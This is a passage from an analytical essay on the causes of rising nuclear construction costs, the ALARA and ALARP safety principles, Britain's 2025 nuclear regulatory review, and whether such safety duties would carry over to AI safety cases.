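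The formula for interest during construction includes a factor of one half because the owner borrows the money gradually. For a typical American plant of 1987, with an overnight cost of $2.53 billion and 98 months of construction, it gives $413 million at 4 per cent interest and just over $1 billion at 10 per cent. If a regulator's demands delay such a plant by two years, the cost of the delay depends heavily on the interest rate, which the regulator does not set. Interest rates and construction times both rose in the 1970s. Interest made up about 35 per cent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65 per cent for those begun a decade later. That works out to a final bill of about $154 per $100 of overnight cost for the earlier plants and $286 for the later ones.

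American companies also seldom built the same plant twice. Four competing suppliers sold reactors to many utilities, which hired different firms to design the rest of the plant. South Korea settled on one standard design in 1984, and a single company built it repeatedly. Pielke treats the lack of standardization as a cause distinct from regulation, but the two are hard to separate in practice because a new rule can force changes to a design that the builder meant to repeat. Such changes may be why even the standard American designs became more expensive.

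Growth in demand for electricity also slowed, after utilities had ordered reactors expecting decades of fast growth to continue. Utilities that no longer needed the power had less reason to hurry, and each year of delay added interest. Koomey and colleagues note that 40 per cent of American reactor cancellations came before Three Mile Island. They accept that the accident raised costs, partly through stricter rules, but argue that the industry was already in trouble.

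### The case that regulation was the main cause

The writer Alex Chalmers blames regulation for most of the rise. In *The bad science behind expensive nuclear* (Works in Progress, 2025), he argues that a mistaken theory of radiation damage led regulators to demand ever lower doses at almost any price. He writes that regulatory changes in the decade to 1980 raised the cost of an American plant by 176 per cent.

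He supports this with physical quantities, which inflation and interest rates cannot distort. Between 1973 and 1980, the cabling in an American nuclear project rose from 670,000 yards to 1.3 million, and the concrete from 90,000 cubic yards to 162,000. The labour needed per unit of output roughly tripled between 1972 and 1980. Reactors were getting larger at the time, which would explain some of the extra concrete and cable, but not the extra labour per unit of output.

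Chalmers's example of the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee is less convincing. The owner planned to finish it in 1973 for $300 million but finished it in 1981 for $1.7 billion, after the regulator had asked for 23 changes. Consumer prices in the United States roughly doubled over those eight years. The figures appear to be in nominal dollars. If so, inflation accounts for a good part of the difference.

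His comparison with France is better evidence. A small group of French engineers and officials settled safety questions among themselves in the 1960s, and the country had no codified technical rules for nuclear safety until the end of the 1970s. France ordered most of its reactors under this informal system or soon after it, and built them at a fairly steady cost. However, France also had one state utility building long runs of the same design, so light regulation can't fully explain the steady cost. Chalmers himself lists falling coal prices and flat demand for electricity among the reasons orders collapsed.

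Jack Devanney, who founded the reactor company ThorCon and wrote *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop*, puts regulation's share higher still. According to AI Impacts, he estimates that the full cost of nuclear electricity, including construction, is $70–120 per megawatt-hour under American rules and could be as little as $30–40 under better ones. On those numbers, regulation would account for between two fifths and three quarters of the cost. Devanney has a commercial interest in selling reactors, and his lower estimate assumes a system of regulation that nobody has tried.

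People often reply that American builders have lost the skills they once had. A contributor to a discussion on Devanney's newsletter answered that American companies began 65 plants before 1971, with little experience and many different designs, and that 47 of those plants are still running. This is fair evidence against the idea that only experienced builders can build a reactor, but it doesn't show that the same companies could have built the more complicated plants of 1980 for the same money, even with a more lenient regulator.

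The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* accuses progressive supporters of nuclear power of denying that regulation had a significant effect on cost, because admitting it would commit them to deregulation. On the evidence above, regulation did have a significant effect. But most of the researchers who disagree with Chalmers and Devanney accept this and dispute how large the effect was.

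### The case that it was one cause among several

Forsyth and colleagues, a group from MIT, two American national laboratories and a Norwegian university, produced the newest estimate in 2026. They compared two model plants from the database that Eash-Gates and colleagues had used, both representing American reactors that entered service in 1987. The better-run plant took 72 months to build and cost $1.46 billion overnight (excluding interest), while the median plant took 98 months and cost $2.53 billion. They then asked who had caused the difference in cost, which was $1.31 billion with interest.

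They attributed 40.6 per cent of it to designers and managers, 26.1 per cent to construction subcontractors, 22.2 per cent to the regulator and 11.2 per cent to equipment suppliers. They attributed 13 per cent of the delay to the regulator.

These figures depend on several assumptions, and the researchers call the exercise stylised. They attributed all the rework caused by starting construction with an incomplete design to the regulator, although they say designers would have caused some of it. That makes the regulator's share too high. They also assumed an interest rate of 4 per cent, well below what utilities paid in the 1980s.

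A larger reason why 22.2 per cent may understate regulation's share of the cost rise is that both plants had to meet the rules of 1987. If those rules required twice as much cable as the rules of 1970, both plants bought the extra cable, and its cost does not appear in the difference between them. Even the better-run plant cost more than $2,000 per kilowatt in 2010 money, about twice the level of the 1960s. Rules that applied to all plants could explain much of that doubling.

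The comparison does show how much costs depended on the builder. Under the same national rules and in the same year, the median plant cost 74 per cent more than the better-run one. An American government study from the 1980s, which Forsyth and colleagues cite, found that overnight costs were 35 per cent lower when the utility managed construction itself instead of hiring another firm.

Some of the expense also comes from the technology. Austin Vernon, who writes about energy, pointed out in 2025 that a nuclear plant employs about twenty times as many people as a gas plant of the same size, and not only because of the NRC. Fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so the operator must be able to cool it through any conceivable disaster. Neutrons corrode some metals and turn others dangerously radioactive. A sensible owner would pay to deal with these problems even without a regulator.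 Vernon says that the American industry's own safety body often sets stricter standards than the NRC's, and that companies do this partly to keep the NRC away.

More recent overruns had a similar mix of causes. Pielke reports that the Department of Energy traced Vogtle's overruns to faulty components, late deliveries, incomplete engineering and an inexperienced workforce. Projects in Finland, France and Britain have also had overruns. A 2022 article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, blamed recent American, French and Finnish overruns on heavy regulation, design choices and mismanagement.

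Pielke accepts several causes too, but he blames regulators for the whole 2.8-fold difference in overnight costs between plants finished before and after Three Mile Island. He reasons that overnight costs exclude interest, so the difference must reflect physical rework and redesign. This doesn't follow, because overnight costs still include the wages of workers waiting for tools, and some plants unfinished in 1979 were late for reasons other than regulation.

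### How much the nuclear warning needs

Nobody has measured regulation's share of the cost rise for whole plants over the whole period. The estimates of 22 and 30 per cent count mainly direct interference and omit much of the rules' indirect effect. The estimates from Chalmers and Devanney are much higher, but they attribute to regulation effects that poor management, high interest rates and one-off designs also helped cause. For American plants of the 1970s and 1980s, a share between about a quarter and about two thirds seems defensible. Part of that range comes from different ways of counting, as the labour bill example showed, and better data would not remove that part.

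The claim that safety regulation caused "much" of the rise is probably true across most of this range. But people who cite nuclear power as a warning usually mean that lighter rules would have kept reactors cheap enough to build in large numbers. Whether that stronger claim is true depends on the price of the alternatives as well as on regulation's share of the rise.

AI Impacts gives figures that allow a rough test. It uses a cost of $150 per megawatt-hour for electricity from a new American reactor, and about 80 per cent of that, or $120, is construction. South Korean construction costs are about a quarter of American ones, which would reduce the $120 to $30 and the total to $60. On the same basis, electricity costs $70–160 from new coal plants and $40–70 from gas.

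AI Impacts assumes that better regulation could achieve this whole saving, but South Korea also had a single builder and a repeated design, which may explain part of it. Suppose instead that regulation caused between a quarter and two thirds of the rise from about $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to Vogtle's $7,730, in 2010 dollars. Removing its share would bring the total down to about $125 if that share was a quarter, or $80 if it was two thirds. Either figure could compete with many coal plants, but not with cheap gas. The strong version of the warning is therefore more plausible for the 1970s and 1980s, when coal was the main rival, than for the years since American gas became cheap.

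For AI, the kind of regulation matters as much as its share of the cost increase. The best-documented way American regulators raised nuclear costs was by changing the rules for plants already under construction. A regulator can make such changes with any rule, even a precise and modest one, and a legislature could forbid them without weakening the final standard. Pielke proposes roughly this for reactors, and would let the NRC order a design change during construction only if it had found a substantial hazard. But the nuclear warning is about duties with no clear end, such as the duty to keep reducing radiation doses, and the cost studies do not separate the expense of those duties from the expense of rules that kept changing.

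## When a duty to reduce risk has no clear stopping point

Alex Chalmers describes in Works in Progress how GE Hitachi, which designs reactors, applied in 2013 to build three of them in Wales. Over four and a half years Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, asked for a series of design changes, including large filters on every ventilation duct in two of the buildings. GE Hitachi pointed out that the changes would cut exposure during routine operation by 0.0001 millisieverts a year, about the dose from eating a banana. People in Britain get two or three millisieverts a year from natural radiation.

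According to the third premise of the nuclear warning, an open-ended duty normally leads to cases like this one. Once an inspector suggests another filter, the company has to install it or argue that it isn't worth the money. Arguing delays the plant and adds interest costs, so the company tends to give in. The designer of the next plant includes the filter from the start, and inspectors look for improvements on that design. Costs can rise a lot this way without anyone making an obviously foolish decision.

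### The claim that savings turn into new requirements

In *ALARA*, Devanney makes the stronger claim that regulators take "reasonably achievable" to mean whatever the operator can afford. On this reading, the regulator can impose any new requirement that would leave nuclear power competitive with coal.

Suppose coal power costs 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and the nuclear industry finds a way to produce power for 4. Devanney argues that regulators will treat the 2-cent saving as room for more safety measures until nuclear power costs about 6 cents again. Investors then have no reason to pay for the next improvement. He adds that this process does not reverse. Nuclear costs rose with coal prices in the 1970s, but regulators kept the extra requirements when coal became cheaper after 1980.

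Chalmers similarly writes that, from 1975, the NRC would not license a plant until the applicant had shown that any further shielding or processing equipment would make the plant unprofitable. Inspectors also began to judge operators on how hard they worked to reduce doses from year to year, not only on whether they kept within the limits.

The strong version of this claim doesn't fit the cost evidence well. If regulators tightened the rules until every saving was gone, well-run and badly run plants would cost about the same. But the MIT-led group compared two model American plants of 1987, and the median one cost 74 per cent more than the better-run one under the same rules. Devanney could reply that regulators write rules for the whole industry, so only savings that everybody makes will disappear. That is reasonable, but then a company with better methods than its rivals can still profit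 from them, which he denies. It seems more plausible to make the weaker claim that standards tend to rise when the industry can bear the cost and seldom fall afterwards.

Devanney's best story is about a government laboratory in Idaho, where a forklift dribbled water along a road while carrying a badly drained cask of spent fuel. The laboratory dug up the forklift's whole path, two feet wide and half a mile long, and hired a firm to repave the road. The new surface contained local slag naturally rich in thorium, and it was more radioactive than the material the laboratory had hauled away for burial. The story illustrates Devanney's simpler point that officials are careless with other people's money. It doesn't show that regulators take whatever an operator can afford, because a laboratory doesn't sell electricity in competition with coal.

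### What the American rules require

The text of the American rules contains no test of what the operator can afford. In 2021 the NRC rejected three petitions to abandon the linear model of radiation risk, and ALARA with it. It described ALARA as a duty to make "every reasonable effort" to reduce exposure to the extent practical. An operator complied if it had taken reasonable measures to track and, where necessary, reduce doses, even if lower doses were possible.

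American regulators also put a money value on radiation dose. They measure a population's dose in person-rems. One person-rem is a dose of one rem (10 millisieverts) to one person, or half a rem to each of two people. The 1975 rule on radioactive releases from reactors used $1,000 per person-rem, so equipment that would spare the surrounding population 20 person-rems a year was worth $20,000 a year. This gave the duty to reduce doses a stopping point, because an applicant that met the rule's other targets did not have to spend more than that, however profitable its plant was going to be. The NRC has since published updated values in NUREG-1530.

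In its 2026 proposal to drop ALARA, the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", the NRC concedes that the dose standards have often operated "without a reasonable stopping point". Operators were expected to use any available way to reduce a dose, however little it achieved. As evidence, the commission notes that companies differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and that their figures are generally well above the one in NUREG-1530, its own guidance on the dollar value of avoiding a dose.

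This supports the critics, since companies are spending more than the regulator's own calculations justify. But the companies chose those figures themselves. Some may have done so for fear of enforcement, which the NRC thinks encourages "rote attempts at dose reduction". Others may have had commercial reasons, such as avoiding the cost of replacing a skilled welder who reaches the annual dose limit and has to stop work.

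The expected savings are also surprisingly small. The NRC expects its whole package of changes to save the industry about $9.53 million a year. At Vogtle's overnight cost, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would cost about $10.8 billion, so the entire industry would save less than 0.1 per cent of the cost of one reactor each year. The estimate leaves out effects that the NRC could not quantify, and these may matter more for new designs than for existing plants. Still, the savings would probably be much larger if rules about radiation doses were the main reason American reactors are so expensive.

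### The British test as a sum

The gross disproportion test within ALARP fits into one line. In Edwards v National Coal Board (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it. Written as a formula, the test requires an operator to install a measure if:

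cost < benefit × disproportion factor

A factor of 1 would make this an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. "Gross" disproportion implies a higher factor, but the court didn't specify one. Britain's 2025 nuclear review considered how to define the term.

Imagine an accident that would kill 100 people and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year. A proposed measure would cut that chance to 1 in 1,000,000 for the 60 years that the plant runs. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, then:

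deaths averted = 100 × (1/100,000 − 1/1,000,000) × 60 = 0.054

benefit = 0.054 × £2 million = £108,000

With a factor of 10, the operator must install the measure if it costs less than £1.08 million. With a factor of 2, the limit is £216,000. A £500,000 measure would therefore be compulsory with a factor of 10 but optional with a factor of 2.

On paper, this duty has a stopping point. A second measure that cut the remaining risk by another nine tenths would avert only 0.0054 deaths, so even with a factor of 10 the operator could refuse to pay more than £108,000 for it. Removing the original risk completely would avert 0.06 deaths, so with the same factor the operator can never owe more than £1.2 million for precautions against this accident, however many measures inspectors propose. That limit holds only if inspectors judge each measure by how much it reduces the risk left by earlier ones.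 If they compare every new proposal with the original risk, there is no limit to the total the operator could owe.

The answer depends on the other inputs as much as on the factor. No reactor has been observed for 100,000 years, so engineers estimate the chance of a severe accident from component failure rates and assumptions about how people behave. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000 and the measure still removed nine tenths of it, the ceiling with a factor of 10 would be £10.8 million. The calculation also leaves out damage to land and property. Counting £1 billion of such damage would add £540,000 to the benefit, five times the value of the lives. A cautious analyst can therefore justify a very expensive measure without changing the disproportion factor.

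We can do a similar calculation for the Welsh filters. Scientists dispute whether such tiny doses do any harm, but suppose they do, and that each sievert (1,000 millisieverts) adds about 5 percentage points to a person's chance of dying of cancer, which is roughly the usual estimate. Sparing someone 0.0001 millisieverts a year for 60 years then reduces that chance by about 3 in 10 million. At £2 million a life, this is worth 60p, or £6 with a factor of 10. For 10,000 people, the higher figure comes to £60,000, which would hardly pay for filters on every duct in two large buildings.

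The British test would probably have let GE Hitachi refuse the changes if routine doses were the only consideration. But the regulator also wanted them because they would make the ventilation work better in an accident. Chalmers answers that the design already had a separate safety system for accidents, with backups, but he gives no figures for the remaining risk.

### How good practice raises the standard

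Usually nobody does a calculation like this, because operators follow "relevant good practice", the precautions that regulators and industry already recognise as standard for a particular hazard. The 61508 Association notes that the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general workplace safety regulator, expects newer plants to be safer than old ones because they benefit from new knowledge and technology.

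Suppose the measure in the worked case costs £3 million, which is too much to be required under the calculation, even with a factor of 10. One operator installs it anyway, perhaps because its site is near a city or because it wants a quick approval. A second operator copies the design. Guidance then lists the measure as good practice, and a third operator has to install it or explain why not. A precaution that failed the cost test has become the standard, even though the accident is no more likely and the measure is no cheaper.

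Companies often do more than the law requires. EDF, for example, caps its British workers' radiation dose at 10 millisieverts a year, which Chalmers notes is half the legal limit.

Good practice is still valuable because it contains lessons from accidents that a single company might never have thought to include in its estimates, and it avoids calculations full of guesses. But adding a precaution is easier than removing one, although removal does sometimes happen. For example, some regulators expect operators to assume that a large pipe could break clean through and whip about, so plants need heavy restraints to hold the pipes. Experience has since shown that pipes usually leak detectably long before they break. The United States has begun to relax the requirement, but Britain has not.

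Even a careful company may struggle to tell when it has reduced risk enough. The 61508 Association asks who should propose the next risk reduction measure, and what happens if nobody can think of one. It also asks whether the designers of a new plant should leave some protection out so that they can add it later to show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). This absurd-sounding question arises because the test covers "additional" measures even when the plant doesn't exist yet.

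*ALARP and Acceptable Risk*, an essay on industrial safety, calls ALARP "inherently circular". Guidance may tell a company to use the best available technology, but the essay argues that this can only mean technology that reduces the risk to an acceptable level, which ALARP was supposed to define. This criticism is too harsh on the legal test, because a calculation with a stated factor isn't circular, but it better describes what happens when companies rely on standards alone. The essay also cites one company's criteria for its designers, which dropped the word "reasonable" and required "every effort" to reduce risks of death between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 2,000 a year.

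### Who gets the blame

Inspectors take the blame for accidents but not for waste, so they have little reason to let a company skip a £3 million measure. Companies also have reasons not to contest such measures. Chalmers cites a 1979 study by the Congressional Budget Office, which estimated that each month's delay to a new reactor cost about $44 million in 2025 dollars, half of it in interest. At roughly $1.5 million a day, a company that won an argument over a £1 million measure would still lose money if the argument delayed the plant by even a day. It would also be arguing with the regulator that decides on its licence. Established operators may not want to argue anyway, because clear dose limits help them contain lawsuits from workers who fall ill, and expensive rules keep out cheaper rivals. This makes the mechanism hard to study, because most of the possibly unnecessary precautions will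 never have led to a formal dispute.

Regulators can also be too lenient. The Atomic Energy Commission promoted nuclear power, regulated it, and tested nuclear weapons. In 1954, fallout from one of its tests injured the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and the commission's chairman suggested that chemicals in the coral had caused the injuries. Congress replaced the commission partly because its roles created a conflict of interest. Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a more recent warning. The airliner had fatal crashes after regulators let Boeing certify much of its own work.

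How cautious officials are therefore depends on what they have to answer for, which a legislature or president can change. President Trump's order of May 2025 gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, so officials now have to answer for delay as well as accidents. The deadline applies whether or not the design has a safety record, so officials will find it harder both to keep asking for trivial improvements and to find a real flaw in an unfamiliar reactor.

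### Whether to repair ALARA or drop it

In *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf defend ALARA against the order. They object in particular to loosening nuclear safety rules so that AI companies can get electricity sooner. Guerra is an engineer, and Khlaaf is the safety engineer who had earlier recommended nuclear regulation as a model for AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big AI companies, published their report.

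Guerra and Khlaaf describe ALARA as "an obligation of means". The operator must weigh a lower dose against cost, technical feasibility, and social and environmental factors, but does not have to reach a particular dose. On this reading, a company that refuses to spend a very large sum on a tiny reduction is following ALARA correctly. Guerra and Khlaaf mention the concern that some operators simply minimise doses, or do too much to win approval, but they would correct these faults in practice and keep the principle. They also argue that critics blame ALARA for delays that have many other causes, and the cost studies support them on this.

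Their description of the duty is accurate, but it also helps explain the complaint. An inspector can measure whether a dose is below a limit, but can only give an opinion on whether a company has weighed its options carefully enough. A company that fears enforcement will therefore go on weighing them for longer than it needs to.

The NRC agrees with Guerra and Khlaaf more than one might expect. It says that ALARA was always meant to require only reasonable reductions, and that it wants to restore that intent. They disagree about the remedy, because the commission has concluded that another clarification would not last. Its own 2021 statement lends this some support, since it already made clear that operators need not pursue the lowest possible dose and apparently changed little. But the NRC saw no need to drop the principle then, and it changed its mind only after a president ordered it to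 reconsider, so it is not a disinterested source.

The order also required the NRC to consider fixed limits for radiation, so that an operator within them would have little more to do. The commission decided that the science didn't support this, because there is no agreed dose below which radiation cannot cause cancer. One review it cites concluded that any such threshold would be no higher than 1 rem, far below the limit of 5 rems a year for workers. The NRC therefore kept a linear model of risk and settled on its graded list of actions, which an operator could use to see what it had to do. The list gives the duty a stopping point, but the NRC chose that point as a matter of policy and did not derive it from biology.

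Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, told reporters that the commission was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott). He expected little change at existing large plants and thought that companies designing smaller reactors would benefit most. But the proposal would also let companies apply for higher dose limits for members of the public in particular cases, and manage workers' doses as an average over several years. Pappas (2026) warns in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people living near nuclear sites could receive higher doses than they do now.

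An essay in Just Security raises concerns about the wider programme, which moves some licensing power to the Energy Department and has already changed safety rules without public comment. The essay predicts a "deregulatory ratchet", in which each layer of review that fails to deliver the promised speed is the next to be removed. This is Devanney's argument in reverse, and it has the same weakness, since somebody may stop the process. But reformers who never say how much regulation would be enough are open to their own objection to ALARA, that it has no clear stopping point.

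The NRC was still preparing to abandon ALARA in late August 2026, according to Brumfiel (2026) in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*. The first major change to its reactor rules under the order came in October. It lets applicants support a commercial licence with test data from government demonstration reactors, according to gHale (2026) in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*. In early December the ALARA proposal still appeared to be awaiting a final decision.

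## What Britain's 2025 nuclear review said about proportion and safety cases

John Fingleton, an economist who once ran the Office of Fair Trading, led the review for the British government. His five-member panel, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, published 47 recommendations in November 2025, covering planning, wildlife and submarines as well as reactors. The review includes the Welsh ventilation filters as a case study. The taskforce agreed with much of the criticism of open-ended duties, but it wanted to repair ALARP and keep it.

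### Risk aversion and process

In his opening letter to the prime minister, Fingleton blamed high costs and delay on a system that "punishes failure but cannot reward success". He thought regulators and companies used complicated procedures to protect themselves, so they could excuse a poor result by showing they had followed the process. Neither had much incentive to weigh the costs and benefits to the public. According to the review, ALARP sometimes works as "a ratchet", because people concentrate on "as low as" and forget "reasonably practicable".

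One of the review's case studies concerns the type of reactor planned for Wales. The designers had put the spent fuel pool on the operating deck, which is normal for boiling water reactors. Some ONR inspectors objected, citing as relevant good practice a 30-centimetre lifting limit at Sizewell B, a plant with a fundamentally different design. One alternative involved a ramp that would have required a 230-metre structure and a redesign of practically the whole site. ONR eventually accepted the original design, so the duty did have a limit in this case, but the company had to spend a lot of time and money to reach it.

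A case at Winfrith, a reactor site being dismantled in Dorset, shows the preference for process. Contractors had been removing asbestos for four years when their approved plan was withdrawn because of a change of regulators. The site operator then had to get its own asbestos licence, although its contractor already held one. This took a year and cost about £8.5 million, and the contractors continued the work in the same way.

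Companies cause some of the problem themselves. One told the taskforce that it had avoided modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would not like it. The regulator said nobody had asked. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment argued for less stringent earthquake protection on a new building and saved about £94 million and nine months. Better rules would not have helped the first company much, since it never found out what the existing rules allowed.

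The best evidence that safety targets ratchet tighter comes from ONR's own documents. In 2006 the regulator lowered its target radiation doses because average doses in the industry had fallen, though it noted that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly. Its target for people living near a site is now less than a hundredth of the dose the average person in Britain receives anyway.

Outsiders cannot check most of the other evidence. The taskforce did not cite the consultation responses or the documents behind its case studies, because it wanted people to speak openly. It also gave no figure for the "substantial cost implications" it attributed to strict dose targets. But ONR accepts much of the diagnosis. Paul Fyfe, one of its directors, told MPs that an earlier survey of ONR's culture had found something very similar, with people sometimes looking for perfection when "good enough"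 would do (Energy Security and Net Zero Committee, *Revisiting the nuclear roadmap*, transcript, 2026). His admission is more persuasive than anonymous complaints from companies because it reflects badly on ONR.

### The safety case as a working document

The taskforce found that safety cases had become so long and technical that readers could not "see the wood for the trees". Companies and some regulators hired consultants to cope with them, and the consultants had little reason to simplify them.

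The review's fifth recommendation is that companies and regulators shorten safety cases and return them to their original purpose of helping the dutyholder run the plant. Under this recommendation, company leaders would agree with regulators early on that simplicity is a shared aim. The people who work closest to the hazards would lead the removal of redundant checks, and inspectors would challenge unnecessary complexity.

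Ministers agreed, saying in the UK government's formal response, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), that safety cases should be concise, practical statements that dutyholders own and understand. ONR published its revised guidance on safety cases in June. Fyfe expected a wider review to cut the regulator's guidance and documentation by 30 to 40 per cent towards the end of the year.

Even with these changes, a company cannot pass a hold point until ONR finds the safety case adequate, so an engineer who is unsure what the inspector wants will be tempted to add another appendix. Shorter guidance will help only if inspectors accept shorter cases and companies believe they will.

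### Who decides how much risk is tolerable

The taskforce thought the government should decide where each of the three bands of risk begins, because that is a judgement about how society values the benefits and risks of nuclear power. Ministers had not given enough guidance, so ONR had used its own numbers.

Once a risk is low enough by ONR's numbers, inspectors stop pressing for improvements, but the law still requires the company to do more if it reasonably can.

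Under the taskforce's sixth recommendation, ministers would define the risk bands for the nuclear sector. They would also formally direct the Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency to treat any risk in the "broadly acceptable" band as already as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) "unless there are strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". The taskforce considered a "safe harbour", a fixed level at which a risk would always count as ALARP, but decided that a presumption would be enough. Companies would know much more clearly when they had reduced a risk enough, though an inspector with strong enough reasons could still ask for more.

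A national definition could also take account of benefits that an inspector has to ignore. Each of the two reactors under construction at Hinkley Point C in Somerset should produce about 12 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The taskforce estimated that generating that much from gas would emit 4.8 million tonnes of carbon. Regulators applying ALARP cannot count the gas that power stations burn while a reactor is delayed. The taskforce wanted ministers to consider those emissions when deciding how much risk was tolerable.

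The government said it accepted all 47 recommendations, but its version of this one was more cautious. An independent expert panel would define the terms, and regulators would then "consider and implement as appropriate" the panel's conclusions. The panel could not revise the legal dose limits, the linear model of radiation risk or the three-band framework. Ministers promised further action if the result fell short of the taskforce's intent.

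The panel was due to report by June 2026 but does not appear to have published anything by early December. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that at the end of September the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations and said that some definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. A separate panel under Lord Vallance has met (Office for Nuclear Regulation, *experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel*, 2026), but its job is to oversee the reforms.

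ONR may therefore publish its new assessment principles this month before anyone has told it how much risk those principles should allow. It has gone ahead with the parts that do not depend on the panel. In a new policy, it tells inspectors that relevant good practice is a regulatory concept that the law does not prescribe. This should make it harder to treat the latest plant's features as compulsory for the next plant.

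### Whether to replace "grossly disproportionate" or define it

The taskforce reported that, in practice, the operator of a plant at the limit of tolerable risk can refuse a safety measure as grossly disproportionate only if it costs at least ten times its benefit. At a plant whose risks are already broadly acceptable, the cost only has to equal the benefit. A £500,000 measure with a benefit of £108,000 would be compulsory at the first plant and optional at the second.

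The law behind this practice is unsettled. In some judgments the test is whether the cost is disproportionate, and in others whether it is grossly disproportionate. In a 2011 Supreme Court case about an older factories law, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on wording that requires employers only to do what is reasonably practicable. Lawyers disagree about whether his remark binds other courts.

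The taskforce wanted to drop "grossly" altogether. Its eighth recommendation proposes secondary legislation under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 that would ask whether a measure was proportionate, judged by:

- the nature of the hazard
- how likely it is to occur
- how much harm it could do, and to how many people
- the cost, time and difficulty of the measure
- any relevant policy guidance from ministers or regulators
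- whether the measure might prevent a desirable activity, wholly or in part

The last item would be a real change because it makes lost benefits part of the legal test. But the list does not assign weights to the items, so a company could find the outcome harder to predict than under a published factor of 10, even if it won more often.

Ministers chose to keep the phrase and define it in law. They promised a consultation by summer 2026 and final changes by the end of the year, and said they would maintain the level of protection for workers and the public. This could be a much smaller reform than the taskforce intended. A definition that fixed the factor at 10 for every plant would be stricter than current practice for low-risk plants, while a factor of 2 would relax the duty for plants near the limit. No consultation seems to have opened by early December, so the government will almost certainly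 miss its end-of-year deadline.

Legislation is also outstanding for the Commission for Nuclear Regulation, which the taskforce proposed to take the most important decisions and settle disputes between regulators. In September, ONR was still acting as interim lead regulator until Parliament could create the commission, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). Bradstock's *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (2026) reported in November that the government still planned to finish the whole overhaul by the end of 2027. That month, industry leaders and regulators sent the Chancellor a joint reply to an open letter about excessive risk aversion, warning that Britain risked "an energy security gap" without urgent reform, according to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor's call* (2026).

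### Political direction and independent safety decisions

The main legal objection is that ministers could influence decisions that the law leaves to independent regulators. 39 Essex Chambers' *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026) points out that ONR works at arm's length from ministers so that political and economic pressure does not affect its safety decisions. If an inspector approved a reactor because the government wanted it quickly, opponents could ask a court to review the decision. The chambers also sees some value in having several regulators with different legal duties that can scrutinise each other, and a single commission might lose that benefit.

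The taskforce had anticipated part of this, saying that ONR's safety decisions must not be open to outside intervention and that the commission should be equally independent. Mustafa Latif-Aramesh, a lawyer who served on the taskforce, told MPs that "complexity is not safety" and that large amounts of paperwork do not help in an incident. He added that failing to build reactors also carries risks. Fyfe told the same hearing that safety standards would remain and that each regulator would stay independent.

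This answer is convincing on tolerable risk. Ministers who publish a general limit in advance are not deciding whether a particular reactor meets it, and elected politicians have a better claim than inspectors to decide how much risk the public should bear. The answer is less convincing for some of the other plans. The government intends to give ONR a statutory objective to further the government's growth, climate and national security goals. The taskforce's commission could also direct regulators on a live application at the developer's request. Both would bring political or commercial pressure much closer to individual decisions.

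Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026) that the whole programme rests on assumption rather than evidence, plays down safety risks and denies that there are any trade-offs. The taskforce did take the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. But it also wrote that a regulatory system "must acknowledge trade-offs", so the charge of denying them is too strong as a description of the review.

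It fits some of the public defence of the reforms better. Latif-Aramesh told MPs that none of the recommendations would affect the outcome of having safe and reliable nuclear power. But if companies are allowed to refuse measures they must now install, some plants will be slightly less safe than they would have been. That trade-off may well be worth making, because the money could do more good elsewhere.

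### Lessons beyond nuclear power

Fingleton wrote that, in his experience, cost and delay in other sectors had the same causes. The taskforce addressed its recommendations to the nuclear sector and said only that they might be relevant elsewhere. Keir Starmer, who commissioned the review as prime minister, wanted to apply its lessons across industrial strategy.

The proposal on gross disproportion could have applied most widely, because the 1974 Act covers employers of every kind. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, welcomed it as important well beyond the nuclear industry. His law firm, Burges Salmon, had an interest in the proposal because it had suggested a test to the taskforce that was identical in substance. The government has since described its own plan as a way to help nuclear employers.

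The review does not apply its lessons to AI regulation. It mentions AI as a source of electricity demand, a tool for safety experts and a national ambition that depends on nuclear technology. The government's response also describes AI as a tool for safety analysis, and neither Nail nor 39 Essex Chambers extends the argument to AI rules. Anyone who cites the review against safety cases for AI models is therefore making their own comparison.

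## Whether AI safety cases would carry nuclear-style burdens

The fourth premise of the nuclear warning is that safety duties would burden AI developers much as they burden reactor builders. British regulators adopted safety cases in 1965, after the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor, and operators of railways, oil rigs and high-rise flats now write them too. AI researchers began to take up the idea seriously around 2024. Their proposals differ in how much nuclear practice they copy, and the AI laws passed so far include very little of it.

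### What the proposals ask of a developer

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. It describes a safety case as a report that a developer writes about one system before a major decision, usually whether to release it. A reviewer inside or outside the company checks the report before it goes to the decision-maker, such as the board or a regulator. The report has to overcome a starting assumption that the system is unsafe.

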